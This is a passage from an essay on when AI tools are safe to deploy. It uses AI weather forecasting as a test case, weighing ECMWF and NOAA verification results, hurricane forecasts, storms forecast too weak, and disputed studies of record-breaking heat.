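If the chance of danger is 0.5%, the losses from waiting for the study outweigh the gains. At 5%, waiting is much better than never checking, but using the tool during the study is better still. Waiting is the best choice only when the chance of danger exceeds 10%.

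The last column applies only to tools that can be withdrawn. A hospital can switch off an image reader the same day, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. So the argument about delay is strong for a reversible tool whose worst failure is limited, but weak for an open release that might contribute to a catastrophe. It also depends on someone doing the study promptly and acting on the result, which did not happen with the older mammography software.

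Meeting the criteria need not cause much delay. A service can run AI beside its existing system, as weather centres have done, and collect much of the evidence while the public benefits.

### Could anything pass?

The seven criteria are strict, and if no technology could meet them, it would mean little if radiology or drug design failed. AI weather forecasting is a useful test case because anyone can check each forecast against the weather a few days later.

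A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. An AI forecast starts from a similar estimate but predicts what comes next from patterns in decades of past weather. Forecasters often run a model many times with small variations. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, gives a rough probability for each outcome.

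The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services, began issuing an AI forecast in February 2025 and an AI ensemble that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI systems' errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based system for forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the AI systems give the equivalent of half a day to a day of extra warning. The AI ensemble run by NOAA, the American weather agency, also adds about a day of useful forecasting, according to *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. A hybrid that combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones consistently does better than either kind alone.

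AI has been especially good at predicting where hurricanes will go. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September, Google DeepMind's model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's track forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had also beaten them at most lead times the year before.

These results only partly meet the criterion on measured benefit. They come from live forecasts and real weather, which makes them much better evidence than a test on old images. But a better forecast saves lives only if officials issue a warning and people act on it, and none of these evaluations measured lives saved.

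People quickly discover errors in everyday forecasts. ECMWF publishes its scores online, and Levit's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced public scoring pages for the American AI forecasts from 17 June 2026. ECMWF also reviews its forecasts of major events. Its *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) acknowledges that ECMWF forecasts made two weeks ahead captured the timing of the first three heatwaves in France but missed the one in August.

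This scoring showed that ECMWF's AI predicts the paths of tropical cyclones well but makes the storms much too weak. Lowry writes that its intensity forecasts in 2025 were worse than assuming typical values from past storms. In August 2026, the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, but it applies only to the single AI forecast. Professional forecasters rely more on the ensemble, which still lacks the correction. Finding out after landfall that a forecast was too weak is too late for that storm, and forecasters can protect people from the next one only because they know about the bias and have other forecasts to consult.

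ECMWF's upgrade on 12 May 2026 is good evidence on re-checking. ECMWF's AI starts each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere made by the physics-based system, which was about to change. The centre explains in its upgrade notes that the existing AI ensemble did worse when staff started it from the new system's experimental data. Staff trained a new version on that data, gave users test forecasts, and switched both systems on the same day. In Scotland, an upgrade to the mammography machines had similarly altered an AI's scores, but researchers discovered this only afterwards.

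The physics-based system is also a working fallback, because it runs every day and doesn't need the AI. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls it "indispensable" for detailed forecasts. It divides the world into cells about 9 kilometres across, compared with 31 for the AI. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), the centre aims to combine the two approaches rather than replace physics-based modelling. A weather service that relied on AI alone to save money would lose this fallback. ECMWF's current AI also needs the physics-based system for its starting point.

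Misuse and broad abilities are minor concerns in AI weather forecasting. An attacker could use a weather forecast to plan an attack, but good forecasts were free long before AI, so AI adds little risk. ECMWF publishes a full list of its AI ensemble's inputs and outputs, which include temperatures, winds, waves and soil moisture. The ensemble can't follow written instructions, write programs or send messages.

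### Record-breaking weather

The hardest test for AI forecasts is weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with ECMWF's single physics-based forecast on cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. Most of the AI models were better at predicting temperature overall, but the physics-based model was better on records at nearly all lead times. The AI models underestimated record heat, and their errors were larger the further the temperature exceeded the old record.

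Zhang and colleagues note that such events contribute little to overall scores. Suppose one forecast in 1,000 is for a record, where errors are most dangerous. If AI cuts the average error on the other 999 from 2.0 to 1.8 degrees but doubles the error on the record from 2 to 4, the overall average still improves by about 10%, from 2.0 to 1.8.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of AI models' apparent weakness on record heat comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise the squared error, which encourages them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 37°C, the average is 38°C. If the existing record is 40°C, a single forecast of 38°C doesn't show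 the 20% chance of breaking it, but an ensemble can.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also account for false alarms.

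The advantage was smaller when the researchers used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The results were mixed against another widely used reference dataset. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it doesn't show that AI can predict record winds or rain.

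In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later investigated why studies disagree. They ran three single-forecast AI models and the physics-based one on the same records. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the times a record occurred. That method ignores false alarms, so it would favour a forecaster who predicted a record every day. The AI models generally did better on scores that included false alarms. Most of the AI models' errors on extremes were misses, while the physics-based model's were mainly false alarms.

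Which model is better therefore depends partly on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. One of the scores that favoured AI can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A public warning service might well want to penalise misses more heavily, since an unnecessary heat warning usually does less damage than a deadly heatwave nobody expected.

The least favourable plausible assumption is that AI is worse than physics-based models at predicting record-breaking weather. A service that issued only AI forecasts would then miss some disasters that its old system would have caught, and would fail the test. Zhang and colleagues want further testing and development before anyone relies solely on AI models for early warnings. A service that ran both kinds of forecast would still have the physics-based warning, so adding AI would not make a missed disaster much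 more likely, as long as forecasters took that warning seriously.

Forecasters who have seen AI outperform physics-based models for two years might dismiss a physics-based forecast of record heat as another false alarm. None of these studies tested whether they would. Weather centres could test this fairly cheaply with past cases in which the AI missed a record that the physics-based model predicted. They could show one group of forecasters both forecasts and another group only the physics-based one, then compare the warnings each group issues.

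AI weather forecasting that runs alongside a physics-based system therefore comes close to meeting all seven criteria. It mainly lacks that experiment and a measurement of how much people gain from better forecasts. Weather services could do both without switching the AI off.
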